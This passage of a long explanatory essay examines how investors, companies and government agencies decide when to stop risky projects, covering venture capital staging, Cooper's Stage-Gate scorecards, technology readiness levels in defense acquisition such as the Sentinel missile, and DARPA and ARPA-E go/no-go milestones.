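Their main example is a company that planned a large, irreversible investment in services using Bluetooth, which was new at the time. McGrath advised the team to start with small markets where customers would pay for what the technology could already do. The company later closed the separate venture and added its work to an existing business. McGrath and colleagues say the smaller initial commitment made that change easier. This is plausible, but it is one case reported by the person who gave the advice. It also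 fits Adner and Levinthal's account, because the project survived in a new form after its original plan had failed.

In their rejoinder, *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal complain that their critics treat abandonment as a simple problem of implementation and ignore what is lost by stopping efficiently. They seem to be right about this. A spending limit or an independent evaluator makes a stop more likely, but someone must still decide whether a new direction is a discovery or just an excuse to continue.

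Judging a redirected project as a new proposal can reduce the conflict. If the new direction needs another $10 million and might pay $60 million, it should have at least a 17% chance of success, however much the team has learned. This is consistent with Adner and Levinthal's distinction between levels, in which the firm as a whole can stay open to new directions while each project has a narrow mandate. The approach works only if the people who judge the new proposal are not the ones who want the old project to survive.

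### How venture capitalists stage their investments

Venture capitalists have one advantage over the managers Adner and Levinthal describe. A startup without enough income runs out of cash on a foreseeable date, and it stops if its investors do nothing.

Investors commonly stage venture financing in two ways. In round financing, the startup raises enough for a year or two of work and then negotiates again, at a new price and sometimes with new investors. In a tranched round, the parties agree on the whole sum and the price at the start, but the investor pays the money in portions (tranches). A contract may tie each tranche to a milestone, such as a working prototype. Such a tranche works more like a go/no-go milestone, although the investor may waive a missed one, whereas a new round depends on the investors' judgment at the time.

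Venture capitalists also commonly negotiate rights to replace management or abandon the investment. If they refuse to fund the next round, the founders can look for other investors, sell the company or license its technology. If none of these works, the startup closes and the founders and staff lose their jobs.

Investors have good reason to wait for evidence, because their first impressions predict very little. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe a large, successful venture firm whose partners scored each deal when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the startups' eventual performance was 0.1, so the partners could hardly tell which of their investments would do best. Nearly 60% of the investments returned less than the firm had put in. The partners' scores cover only startups they funded, so the correlation does not measure how well they chose which startups to fund.

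Venture investors appear to stage funding most carefully when they know least about a company. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, examined a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms. Investors concentrated on early-stage and high-technology companies, where founders know much more than outsiders. They monitored firms more frequently in industries with fewer tangible assets, more research spending, and market values further above book value. Gompers concludes that investors gather information periodically and keep the option to stop funding firms that are unlikely to go public.

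Tian (2011), in *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing*, used the distance between investor and startup to measure how hard the startup was to monitor. More distant investors provided money in more rounds, with smaller sums in each and less time between them. Staging was associated with better outcomes only when the startup was far away. A likely explanation is that a nearby investor can learn much of the same information by visiting.

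More stages are not always better. Roth (2018), in *Flexibility Versus Agency*, models a startup that can run more cheaply if it receives more of its money at the start. But the investor then loses the value of waiting and takes a greater risk that the founders will use the money in ways that do not serve the investor. The best schedule depends on whether the saving outweighs these drawbacks.

### Cheaper experiments after cloud computing

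If staging is valuable because tests are cheap, investors should change what they fund when tests become cheaper. Ewens and colleagues studied a sudden drop in cost that came in 2006, when Amazon began renting out storage and computing power through Amazon Web Services. Until then, an internet startup had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. Afterward, it could rent a little capacity and add more if customers came.

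Their model gives the lowest chance of first-stage success that an investor should accept:

minimum chance = cost of stage 1 / (expected payoff after a pass − cost of stage 2)

Suppose that a startup which passes its first stage has a 40% chance of selling for $100 million and needs another $10 million to get there. It is then worth $30 million before the new money goes in. If the first stage costs $4 million, the investor needs at least a 13.3% chance that the startup will pass. If the first stage costs $2 million, 6.7% is enough, so a startup with a 90% chance of failing that stage becomes worth funding.

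Ewens and colleagues tested this on 8,961 US startups that received their first early-stage investment between 2002 and 2010. They sorted industries by how much a typical firm stood to gain from cloud services. The group that stood to gain included software and online retail, and the comparison group included biotechnology and semiconductors. They then measured how much more the first group changed after 2005 than the second, which removes trends common to both.

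First investments in the affected industries shrank by 15% to 27% relative to the others, or about $670,000 to $1.3 million. The number of newly funded startups rose from about 375 a year to more than 700, while in the other industries it rose from 350 to 450. Investors gave each startup less attention. The probability that one of them took a board seat was 14% lower, and 21% lower among investors who had been active before 2006. They also backed younger founders and fewer people who had started a company before.

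More of these startups failed, and fewer received a second investment. But those that did raise more money gained 15% to 20% more in value between rounds than their counterparts in other industries, and successful exits returned more relative to the capital invested. Ewens and colleagues therefore think that many of the additional startups were long shots, with a small chance of a large success, rather than simply worse companies. A long shot that passes its first test should gain more in value, because investors had expected it to fail.

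The explanation fits several results, including the finding that total funding was no lower among startups that had survived three years. Cloud computing made it cheaper to find out whether a business would work, but did not reduce the funding a successful one eventually needed. Other changes in the internet industry could account for part of the pattern, although the results held when Ewens and colleagues excluded firms connected with mobile apps and, separately, when they excluded 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis for venture capital. Two of the three authors advise and invest in Correlation Ventures, a venture fund that supplied some of the data.

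The change helped some kinds of innovation more than others. Funding did not fall in industries with slow or expensive tests, but their share of total funding fell. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf make a related point about clean energy and cancer treatment, where it takes many years and a lot of money to learn whether an idea works. Investors who rely on the option to abandon will tend to avoid such fields, however much society might gain from them.

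### Founders who dress up interim results

A founder who knows that a weak result will end the funding has a reason to make the result look stronger. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) analyzes this incentive in a mathematical model, without data from real startups. In the model, the investor can abandon the project after seeing its short-term performance, which the founder can artificially improve. In an earlier version, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), the founder always does this if the investor holds an ordinary mixture of debt and shares.

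The damage can be large even if the founder succeeds only some of the time. If the team on the earlier project with a $60 million payoff could turn half of all failed tests into passes, the true positive rate would rise from 80% to 90%, but the false positive rate would rise from 20% to 60%. Most projects would then pass the gate, and the value of this one would fall from $3.3 million to about $0.65 million.

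Cornelli and Yosha's solution is a convertible security, such as a loan that the investor may exchange for shares. A founder who exaggerates the startup's prospects makes the investor more likely to convert the loan and take a larger part of the profits, which leaves less for the founder. With the right terms, the founder does better by reporting honestly. Convertible securities are common in venture capital, as the theory would suggest, but investors have other reasons to use them. This remedy is harder to copy inside a company or a public agency, where researchers seldom own a share of the result.

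### Refusals that say little about the startup

A startup can also pass its test and still lose its funding because investors have no money for the next round, which Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call financing risk. A better test would not prevent this kind of false kill. Investors can protect a startup by giving it more money at the start, but then they give up part of their option to abandon it. This choice is hardest for the most novel projects, which also gain the most from staging.

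Their earlier research on startups first funded between 1984 and 2004 fits this account. Companies funded when venture money was plentiful were more likely to fail. But those that went public had higher valuations and more patents than their counterparts from leaner years, and other inventors cited their patents more often. Investors seem to take greater risks on new technology when they expect someone to fund the next stage.

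Parry points out in a paper on startup finance that fast-growing companies with little revenue have difficulty borrowing, and that they turn to venture capitalists because these investors, unlike banks, supply equity and finance operating losses. A startup that is still losing money therefore has few alternatives if venture investors turn it down, and a mistaken refusal can close it for good.

Investors also make the opposite mistake. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf give several reasons why a venture firm may keep funding a startup after bad news, including a partner's attachment to a pet project and the firm's desire for a reputation as friendly to founders. Founders Fund, for example, advertised that it had never removed a founder. Such a reputation attracts founders who fear being shut down, but it also gives the firm a reason to choose safer startups, because an investor who has promised not to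 stop early loses most on projects whose first results could be very bad.

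## Cooper's Stage-Gate process in industrial product development

A project inside a manufacturer keeps its engineers and budget until somebody takes them away, so the company needs set points at which it can decide to do so. Cooper's Stage-Gate process is a widely used way of setting them. Cooper (2026) recounts in *Stage-Gate®* that he derived the process by watching teams at leading companies take very successful products from idea to launch, then mapping what they had done.

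### From idea to launch

The full version, for major new products, begins with a search for ideas. Five stages follow, with a gate before each one.

| Gate | Stage that follows | What the stage must produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Idea screen | Concept | A clear concept and a first view of its market and feasibility, mostly from desk research |
| 2. Second screen | Business case | Customer research, feasibility studies, financial forecasts, a product definition and a plan |
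| 3. Go to development | Development | A working prototype ready for customers to test, and a design for the production process |
| 4. Go to testing | Testing and validation | Evidence from field trials and trial production that the product works, that customers accept it and that the company can make it reliably |
| 5. Go to launch | Launch | Full production and sales, followed by a formal review |

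The managers who decide at each gate, called gatekeepers, come from different departments, and more senior people take over as the stakes rise. In *Optimizing the Stage-Gate Process*, Edgett and Cooper describe a first gate run by a small group of mid-level managers. The group meets every month or two and can immediately assign two or three people to an idea. For larger projects, the business's leadership team often staffs Gates 3, 4 and 5.

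Most ideas fail at Gate 1. The people who proposed them get written reasons, and the ideas go into a "vault" where other employees can read and improve them. A manager periodically brings improved ideas back to be reviewed again, which gives the company some chance of noticing a good idea it rejected at this stage.

The project team knows before each gate which results it must present. The gatekeepers judge these results against two kinds of criteria. "Must meet" criteria are yes-or-no questions that can end a project outright. "Should meet" criteria are desirable qualities that the gatekeepers score and add up. *Management of Innovation* (Bortoluzzi, 2023), a lecture course that reproduces some of Cooper's articles, explains both kinds.

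### A scorecard for an invented project

Suppose a kitchen appliance maker has a business case for a countertop water filter, and the team asks at Gate 3 for the money to develop it. The gatekeepers first confirm that the filter fits the company's strategy, that it can legally be sold and that the team has finished the required studies.

Four gatekeepers then separately score the filter from 0 to 10 on each of the five factors that Cooper and Sommer (2023) recommend in *Dynamic Portfolio Management for New Product Development*. The company has set a pass mark of 65 out of 100, and an average below 4 on any factor signals a kill.

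| Factor | Marketing | R&D | Operations | Finance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission and strategy | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8.0 |
| Appeal to customers | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8.0 |
| Fit with the company's strengths | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7.0 |
| Technical feasibility | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Reward versus risk | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7.0 |
| Total out of 100 | 78 | 64 | 64 | 62 | 67 |

The filter's total score passes, but only because the marketing director rated it so highly. The other three gatekeepers all scored it below 65. The filter also falls short of the minimum for technical feasibility.

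In Cooper and Sommer's procedure, the scores appear on a screen, and the people who gave the highest and lowest ones have to defend them. The head of R&D might explain that the membrane clogged within three weeks in every laboratory test. If nobody has an answer, the gatekeepers kill the project. If the team didn't run the tests properly, the gatekeepers recycle the project so that the team can repeat them. If the filter scores well but better projects need the same engineers, they put it on hold. A go decision comes with a budget, staff and a date for the next gate.

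The minimum scores matter because a high mark on one factor can hide a very low one on another. In a sample scorecard that Bortoluzzi reproduces, eight gatekeepers approve a project with an average score of 34.4 out of 60, although four of them give it zero for reward versus risk.

Companies usually judge the reward by net present value (NPV), the profit they expect from a project after its remaining costs, discounted to today's money. Cooper and Sommer consider NPV correct in theory but unreliable in practice. They cite Procter & Gamble, whose forecasts were on average less than half the NPV its products achieved. A company can make this comparison only for products it has launched. If Procter & Gamble's forecasts for the projects it killed were also too low, some of those projects were probably false kills.

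Cooper and Sommer write that scorecards have predicted success with up to 83% accuracy before development starts. That figure comes from a Dutch test, published in 1988, of an earlier model called NewProd, not their own scorecard. High accuracy also means little when most projects fail, because always predicting failure would be accurate too. Cooper and Sommer think the discussion among the gatekeepers is worth more than the score.

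### Gates with teeth

Many companies hold gate meetings without ever stopping a project. Cooper describes firms in which nobody intended to kill anything after the first approval. Their gates had become progress checks, and a project that was on schedule and within budget continued by default. A project can pass such a check even if customers no longer want the product. Stage-Gate International's *What is the Stage-Gate® Discovery-to-Launch Process?* contrasts a funnel, which narrows as projects drop out, with a tunnel, where every project that enters comes out the other end.

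"Gates with teeth" is Cooper's term for gates where managers can actually refuse a project money and people. His main rule is that a go decision must commit staff to the project at the meeting, which is meant to prevent "approval without resources". If nobody is available, the gatekeepers cannot approve the project. Because a company has a limited number of engineers, this rule limits how many projects it can run.

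To compare projects, as the rule requires, Cooper recommends dividing each project's NPV by the money or working days still needed to finish it. He calls the result the Productivity Index. It excludes money already spent. Cooper and Sommer give a simplified example from a real company, where six projects needed $2.6 million a quarter and the budget was $1.5 million. They ranked the projects using NPV divided by quarterly cost, along with each project's scorecard. The project with the highest NPV, a drilling fluid worth $5.8 million, went on hold because it needed $1 million a quarter. The four projects the company kept were worth $14.1 million together. If it had funded the drilling fluid first, the best use of the remaining $0.5 million would have been a project worth $5.7 million, for a total of $11.5 million.

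However, the index depends on the team's own estimates. A team that understates the remaining work raises the project's NPV and lowers the divisor. The index also climbs steeply toward the end of a project, when little work is left. This is reasonable if the estimates are right, since finishing then costs little, but a project whose team always reports that it is nearly finished will keep scoring well.

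Two further rules make it harder to put off a decision. The project leader must raise a "red flag" as soon as expected sales drop, costs run over budget or a serious technical problem appears, and senior managers may then call an emergency gate. At Procter & Gamble, each team and its managers agreed at every gate on targets for later gates, such as expected sales or a test result. Managers could kill a project that missed any of these targets.

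### The survey evidence

Cooper cites a benchmarking study which found that by 2010, 88% of US firms that develop new products used some form of Stage-Gate. He also cites a 2021 survey by the Product Development and Management Association (PDMA), in which about 54% of firms worldwide used Stage-Gate or something similar. The lower figure may reflect a different sample rather than a decline in use. According to KTU's *Best practices in new product development*, the PDMA survey, which Knudsen and three colleagues published in 2023, covered 651 companies in 37 countries, and only 39 of the companies were North American. Neither figure measures how many firms have gates that stop projects.

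Cooper and Edgett (2012), in *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance*, surveyed companies interested in product innovation about how they use their gates. They drew the companies from the members of a benchmarking organization and the mailing list of their own firm, the Product Development Institute. They received 257 replies and kept 211, mostly from large businesses with median sales of $1 billion. In about half of these businesses, gate meetings did not produce decisions.

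Respondents rated their own business from 0 to 10 on the profitability of new products relative to research spending, performance against sales targets, and performance against profit targets. Cooper and Edgett classed a business as a best performer if it scored at least 7 on two of these measures and at least 4 on the third, and as a worst performer if it scored 3 or less on at least two. The two groups reported very different practices.

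| Practice | Best performers | Worst performers |
|---|---|---|
| Have a clearly defined development process | 90% | 44% |
| Really use the process | 60% | 19% |
| Have specific go/kill criteria | 85% | about 25% |
| Make objective, fact-based gate decisions | just over 50% | 15% |

The gaps are large, and Cooper and Edgett report that they are statistically significant, but the groups seem to be small. The published percentages are consistent with 20 best performers and 27 worst performers out of 155 businesses, so one company would change the best performers' figures by five percentage points.

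The survey also can't show that the gates caused the success. The same person typically judged both the results and the practices, and a manager who is pleased with the company's products may well describe its meetings as objective. Profitable companies can also better afford a careful process. Cooper and Edgett did not report how many projects each business killed, or whether those decisions were right. Both men led the Product Development Institute, which helped run the survey, and Edgett was chief executive of Stage-Gate International, which sells services based on the method.

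The findings are still useful as a description of what companies do. Nearly half of the worst performers had a defined process, but only about a quarter had go/kill criteria, which fits Cooper's complaint about gates that are only progress checks. Knudsen and colleagues concluded from the later PDMA survey that no one capability was necessary or sufficient for the best performance, which is a reason for caution about any single explanation.

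### Strict gates and novel products

The strongest evidence against tough gates comes from *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products* (Sethi and Iqbal, 2008), a survey of 120 projects that had used Stage-Gate. Projects were less flexible when managers repeatedly applied strict, objective criteria. Inflexible projects were more likely to have what Sethi and Iqbal call learning failure, especially when the surrounding technology was changing fast. Novel products did worse in the market when their teams had failed to learn.

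A likely reason is that a team that must meet targets set at an earlier gate has little to gain from discovering that the targets were wrong. This supports the objection McGrath and her colleagues made to rigid criteria, and casts doubt on the premise that the prospect of being stopped does not harm the work.

Like Cooper and Edgett's results, these are correlations from a survey. All 120 projects used Stage-Gate, so the survey can't show how they would have done without gates. Only launched products have market performance, so Sethi and Iqbal's measure of harm leaves out any money that strict gates saved by stopping bad projects.

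Cooper answers such criticism by arguing that companies apply the process too rigidly. In *The Stage-Gate® Idea-to-Launch Process* (2008), he denies that it is linear or rigid and recommends lighter versions for smaller projects. Edgett and Cooper propose a separate process for scientific research, with only two stages and three gates. It allows much more experimentation, and its criteria are more strategic and much less financial. They warn companies not to force science projects through the normal gates.

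Another answer is to combine the gates with agile development, a method from the software industry in which teams build and test something every few weeks. Managers still decide at each gate whether to fund the project, but within each stage the team can revise the product as it learns. Cooper and Sommer describe how Armstrong, a US manufacturer, developed a seamless acoustic ceiling through six working prototypes, testing each with users before starting the next. The company knew roughly what the ceiling had to do but not how to make it, so a detailed specification at Gate 3 would have been largely guesswork.

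Some evidence suggests that companies can loosen the process safely. *Modified stage-gate(r) regimes in new product development*, a study of 72 engineering managers in the car industry, found that firms modified their procedures to work more efficiently without losing much novelty. But Sethi and Iqbal also found that letting projects through gates conditionally did not reduce the harm done by strict criteria.

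### Cooper's doubts about go/kill decisions

Cooper has since come partly to agree with his critics. Cooper and Zhao (2026), in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, suggest that companies may be reaching the practical limits of improving go/kill decisions. They cite research on errors in human judgment and the 2021 PDMA survey, in which only 30% of projects approved for development succeeded in the market, a rate they call worse than a coin toss.

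That comparison is misleading. A coin toss would leave the share of good projects unchanged, and nobody knows what that share was before the gate. If only 5% of proposed projects were good, a gate that raised the figure to 30% would have improved the odds about eightfold. The 30% figure also treats projects stopped at later gates as failures, even if stopping them was right. *Best practices in new product development* (2023) reports a more worrying result, that the success rate of new products stayed constant across the five PDMA surveys since 1995. Better gates should have raised it, unless companies were also taking on harder projects or facing stronger competition.

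Cooper and Zhao propose that gatekeepers ask whether there is a good reason not to continue. If there is none, the project gets a "conditional go" and moves straight into quick tests with customers and in the laboratory. This nearly reverses the burden of proof used in "gates with teeth". They argue that early Stage-Gate systems were designed to keep bad projects out, while Chinese companies in fast-growing markets worry more about killing good ones. Their account of Chinese practice relies heavily on Zhao's observations, and they do not compare the results of the two approaches.

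Such leniency can be worthwhile if a success is worth far more than the next test costs and that test is reliable, as in the simulation by Burt and colleagues. Cooper and Zhao point out that AI tools now let companies build and test prototypes in days rather than months, which makes a mistaken go cheaper. But someone still has to stop the project when a test goes badly. Cooper and Zhao recognize the danger of a "perpetual-go machine", in which a team finishes one short round of work after another and nobody asks whether the product is still worth making. They want gatekeepers to watch each project's value and chance of success on a live dashboard, and to call a review whenever the figures worsen. They looked for such a dashboard for product development but could not find one.

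## Technology readiness levels and acquisition milestones

Cooper's gatekeepers score technical feasibility as one factor among several. Defense and space agencies, which often pay for equipment that nobody has built before, rate it separately using technology readiness levels. The levels run from 1 to 9, based on how far engineers have shown that a technology works and under what conditions.

### The nine levels

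The table follows an invented example, a laser link that lets a satellite send data to the ground.

| Level | What engineers have shown | The laser link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principle holds | Physicists measure how a narrow infrared beam spreads and fades in air |
| 2 | The principle has a possible use | Engineers propose the link and calculate how much data it could carry |
| 3 | The critical function works | On a bench, a steering mirror keeps the beam on a moving target |
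| 4 | The main parts work together in a laboratory | Laser, mirror and detector send data across a room |
| 5 | The main parts work together in a relevant environment | A more realistic version of the same parts works in a vacuum chamber |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | A complete terminal sends data through vacuum and temperature tests, and survives launch vibration |
| 7 | A prototype works in an operational environment | The terminal flies on a test satellite and reaches a ground station |
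| 8 | The final system passes its tests | The finished terminal qualifies on the satellite it was built for |
| 9 | The final system works in real use | The link carries data throughout the satellite's mission |

A relevant environment reproduces the important stresses, such as the vacuum and temperature swings of orbit. An operational environment is the real setting or something very close to it. For the laser link, moving from level 6 to level 7 requires paying for a launch.

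A level applies to a technology in one particular use. If a company put the proven terminal on a fighter aircraft, which shakes and turns sharply, the terminal might drop back to level 4 or 5 until somebody tested it there.

### Where the levels control money

Large US weapons programs normally need three approvals from a senior official called the milestone decision authority. Milestone A opens technology maturation and risk reduction, in which the program builds and tests its riskiest parts. Milestone B opens engineering and manufacturing development, in which a contractor designs the whole system. Milestone C opens production.

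At Milestone A, the statute, as published on govinfo, requires a plan to reduce each known risk and enough resources to finish the maturation phase, but not proof that the technology works. At Milestone B, one condition for approval under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code is that the technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment", which is close to the definition of level 6. If the basis for the approval later changes, the program manager must report it, and the approving official may rescind the approval.

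Congress changed this rule in December 2024. Until then, according to the text on FindLaw, the official had to certify the demonstration on the basis of an independent review. The official now has to confirm in writing that the decision took account of 15 factors, including the demonstration. The same amendment removed a waiver for programs that served critical national security objectives.

The new wording is ambiguous. With no waiver left, an official could treat the demonstration as compulsory, or could consider that it had not happened and approve the program anyway. The second reading seems closer to the section's new title, which replaced "certification required" with "factors to be considered". According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10*, the defense act for fiscal 2026 left the wording in place.

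NASA's key decision points run from A to F. At point C, the agency commits to a cost and a schedule and lets the project move on to final design and construction. NASA generally expects new technologies to reach level 6 by the preliminary design review, shortly before point C. In both systems, a large commitment of money therefore comes just after level 6. Both use the same scale for every program, whereas DARPA's research milestones are targets set for individual programs.

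### Programs that began with immature technology

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses a stricter standard than the law. It considers a technology mature at level 7, or at level 6 for satellites because tests in space are hard to arrange.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examines programs on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route meant to produce a prototype or a usable system within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered it with immature technologies, some of them at level 3 or 4. Seven of the eight still on the route have not yet matured them. Two hypersonic missile programs have delayed moving to the next phase by at least a year. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years.

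This fits the theory, but the comparison is weak because the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, while the missiles have to maneuver at more than five times the speed of sound. That harder task would probably explain both the missiles' low starting level and their delay. Starting at a later stage did not guarantee success either. Four programs joined the route at its fielding stage, which is meant for nearly ready systems, and only one has fully moved into production.

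Starting development with immature technologies does not always ruin a program. The Long Range Standoff weapon, a nuclear cruise missile covered in the same assessment, started this way, but about five years later four of its six critical technologies were mature and it had made nine test flights. Its latest delay was four months, mostly because the old aircraft used in the tests were often out of service. Its cost is less settled, since the program office now bases its budget request on a Pentagon estimate of production costs that is $1.9 billion higher than its own.

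GAO's evidence better supports the narrower claim that programs often cannot invent what they need within five years. That is a reason to keep a technology in low-cost research for longer rather than cancel it. GAO recommends that programs on the fast route start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Defense Department has agreed.

A readiness rule also depends on someone naming the technologies it applies to. Since 2018, 11 programs have entered the fast route without identifying any critical technologies. One was the XM30, an infantry combat vehicle. The Army named its critical technologies seven years after putting it on the route, and several turned out to be immature.

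### What a level leaves out

Every technology starts at level 1, so a low level is not evidence that a project will fail. Nor does a technology's current level indicate how likely it is to reach the next one. Two technologies can both be at level 5 even though one needs only a sturdier case and the other needs a material nobody has found. A better warning sign is that a technology has stayed at the same level for years while the project spent its budget.

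A program that needs several immature technologies may be likely to run late even if each technology will probably be ready on time. If it needs ten, and each independently has a 90% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all ten will be is only about 35%. An average readiness level would hide this risk, because one late technology can delay the whole system. GAO sensibly tracks each program by its least mature critical technology.

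Even when all the parts work, fitting them together can take years. The Air Force is replacing the engines of its B-52 bombers with a commercial model, and it now expects the first usable aircraft 14 years after the program's start. Much of the work lies in adapting an old bomber to the new engine, and GAO does not blame the delay on the engine itself. In its November 2025 acquisition strategy, the Pentagon partly acknowledges the problem, suggesting that readiness assessments for rapid prototypes could concentrate on integration.

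Readiness levels also don't measure how valuable a technology would be if it succeeded. The Army spent seven years developing an augmented-reality headset called IVAS and took delivery of almost 10,000 units. Soldiers found them hard to wear and no better than the equipment they already had, so the headsets will stay in storage. Producing the headset in quantity showed that a factory could make it, but the Army needed to know whether it helped soldiers. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, a readiness level could be perfectly reliable and still have low predictive validity for a project's eventual value.

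### Sentinel's cost breach

US law also requires a review when a weapon becomes much more expensive. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, as it stood in 2024, a breach was "critical" if the cost per unit rose at least 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original one. According to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review*, the Department of Defense must end the program after a critical breach unless a senior official certifies to Congress that it meets set criteria.

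Sentinel is a nuclear missile meant to replace the Minuteman III, which entered service more than 50 years ago. It passed Milestone B in September 2020 with an expected cost of about $77.7 billion (Losey, 2026: *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*). The Pentagon declared a critical cost breach in January 2024. Breaking Defense reported that by July the estimate had risen by about 81%, to $141 billion.

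William LaPlante, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, led the review and certified the program. He had to find that Sentinel was essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would meet the military's requirements, and that the new cost estimates were reasonable. He also had to find that Sentinel mattered more than the programs that would lose money to pay for it, and that its managers could control further cost growth. The Department of Defense noted that LaPlante was already the program's milestone decision authority, so the review did not bring in a new decision-maker.

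None of the five criteria requires officials to judge whether the missile is worth $141 billion. Once they accept that a weapon is essential and that nothing cheaper meets the requirements, a higher price can hardly change their decision. Likewise, the test in the earlier decision tree stopped mattering when the payoff became very large. The certification may still have been right, since a country that wants to keep land-based missiles has to replace the old ones somehow, and the breach did not show that Sentinel would fail.

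As a result of the review, LaPlante rescinded the Milestone B approval and told the Air Force to restructure the program, which was closer to Cooper's "recycle" than to an ordinary "go". In spring 2025 the Air Force gave up its plan to reuse the Minuteman silos and decided to build new ones. Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that the Air Force plans 450 new silos, up to 120 of them on land it does not yet own.

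Officials attribute the overrun to construction and civil engineering, not to the missile. If they are right, a stricter readiness rule would have done little to prevent it, because the difficulty with a silo is its cost and scale. The program has since cut its list of critical technologies from 18 to 15, partly by leaving out large engineering efforts, and only four of the 15 are mature. GAO found that several missile components also had problems in ground tests that could force design changes.

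More than two years after the certification, Sentinel still lacks a new Milestone B. In April 2026 the general in charge promised a cost estimate by the summer (Salem, 2026, *Sentinel cost estimate to be provided this summer*). The figures were still not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. On December 5, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) described the new approval as near. The first test launch is due in 2027, and the program plans to mature most of its technologies in flight and full-system tests. If the approval comes this month, Sentinel will probably enter full development for a second time with most of its critical technologies short of GAO's standard.

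### The end of the M10 Booker

The Army stopped the M10 Booker, an armored vehicle with a large gun for supporting infantry. The decision followed a Defense Department memorandum of April 30, 2025, on Army-wide reform, which called for ending purchases of obsolete systems and cutting "ineffective or redundant programs". GAO attributes the termination to development problems that delayed the program. Both explanations could be true, because delays give the Army more time to change its mind about what it needs.

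The Army canceled the Booker late, after more than seven years of development and when it was already buying the vehicle. The program's expected cost fell by 62%, which implies that the Army had spent or committed more than a third of the total, and ending the contracts will cost an estimated $65 million more. Two other programs in GAO's assessment lasted five years or longer before officials moved to end or curtail them. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate program from 20 ships to two. An Air Force official recommended canceling OCX, a control system for GPS satellites, after 13 years and more than $7 billion, but the Pentagon had not decided by March 2026.

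These cases do not show how often the milestones stop a program early. GAO's assessment covers the most expensive programs, and a program that ended at low cost before Milestone B would seldom have grown large enough to be included.

The Pentagon's 2025 strategy could make late cancellations less common. It calls for grouping weapons by purpose under a single manager, who can weigh a struggling program against other uses of the money. Sentinel already shares a manager with the B-21 bomber, the F-47 fighter and other major Air Force weapons, although these are alike in importance rather than purpose. But the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* presents the new manager's job as cutting bureaucracy and delivering weapons faster, and a manager judged by deliveries has little reason to cancel a program.

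## The Heilmeier questions and go/no-go milestones at DARPA and ARPA-E

DARPA and ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, give much of the power to stop projects to scientists and engineers hired for terms of about three to five years. These officials, called program managers at DARPA and program directors at ARPA-E, design programs, pick the teams (known as performers) and can recommend cutting them. Because they have to leave anyway, they have less reason to keep a program going. *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (National Academies, 2017) reports that program directors who spoke to its committee found the short term motivating and contrasted it with long-term posts in which officials build constituencies.

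### What the eight questions screen out

Each of Heilmeier's questions should rule out a different kind of proposal.

| Question, in substance | A proposal that should fail it |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon? | One with a vague aim, or an aim only specialists can follow |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | One that repeats existing work |
| What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed? | One that offers only more effort on a method that has failed |
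| Who cares, and what difference would success make? | A sound piece of engineering that nobody would use |
| What are the risks? | One whose team has not considered how it could fail |
| How much will it cost? | One that costs more than success would be worth |
| How long will it take? | An open-ended one, or one that would finish too late to matter |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams"? | One that could report progress forever |

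People count the questions differently partly because some of them have two parts. DARPA lists eight items, but the fourth contains two questions, so people who split it count nine. Those who combine cost and time into one question count seven.

The first seven answers help an agency decide whether to start a project. The answers on cost and time also set a budget and an end date, but ending a project on schedule is not a decision to stop it early. The answer on risks suggests what to test, but not how bad a result would have to be to end the project. Only the eighth answer, on exams, can supply a kill criterion, and only if someone writes down the pass mark and what happens to a team that misses it.

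### Turning the answers into a criterion

In 2010 ARPA-E created GRIDS, a program for storing electricity on the grid. According to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018), a team had to project a storage cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour to get funding, far below the prices of the time.

Suppose a team proposes an iron-based battery for such a program. It wants to store a solar farm's daytime output for use at night. Existing batteries cost too much for this, but the team's new electrolyte is cheap. Grid operators would care, because they could burn less gas in the evening. The main risk is that the electrolyte degrades with use. The work will take three years and cost $3 million.

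"Show good durability by the middle of the project" would be a useless milestone because almost any result could pass. A better one starts from the final goal. If the battery must survive 5,000 daily charges, or about 14 years, and lose no more than 20% of its capacity, then at a steady rate it can lose 2% every 500 charges. A laboratory running four charges a day can complete 500 in 125 days. The milestone could read: "By the end of month 18, an outside laboratory must find that the cell keeps at least 98% of its capacity after 500 full charges. If it does not, funding ends."

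This criterion has a date, a number, an independent measurement and a consequence. But it assumes that early capacity loss predicts later loss, which could be wrong. It would wrongly reject some batteries that lose capacity quickly at first and then stabilize, and it would pass some that hold up well for years and then fail. The threshold also leaves very little room for measurement error, so a sensible program director might end the project if the result is below 96% and hold a review if it is between 96% and 98%. The team could also pass with a durable battery that costs $300 per kilowatt-hour, so the project needs a second exam on cost.

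### The speech program that met its target

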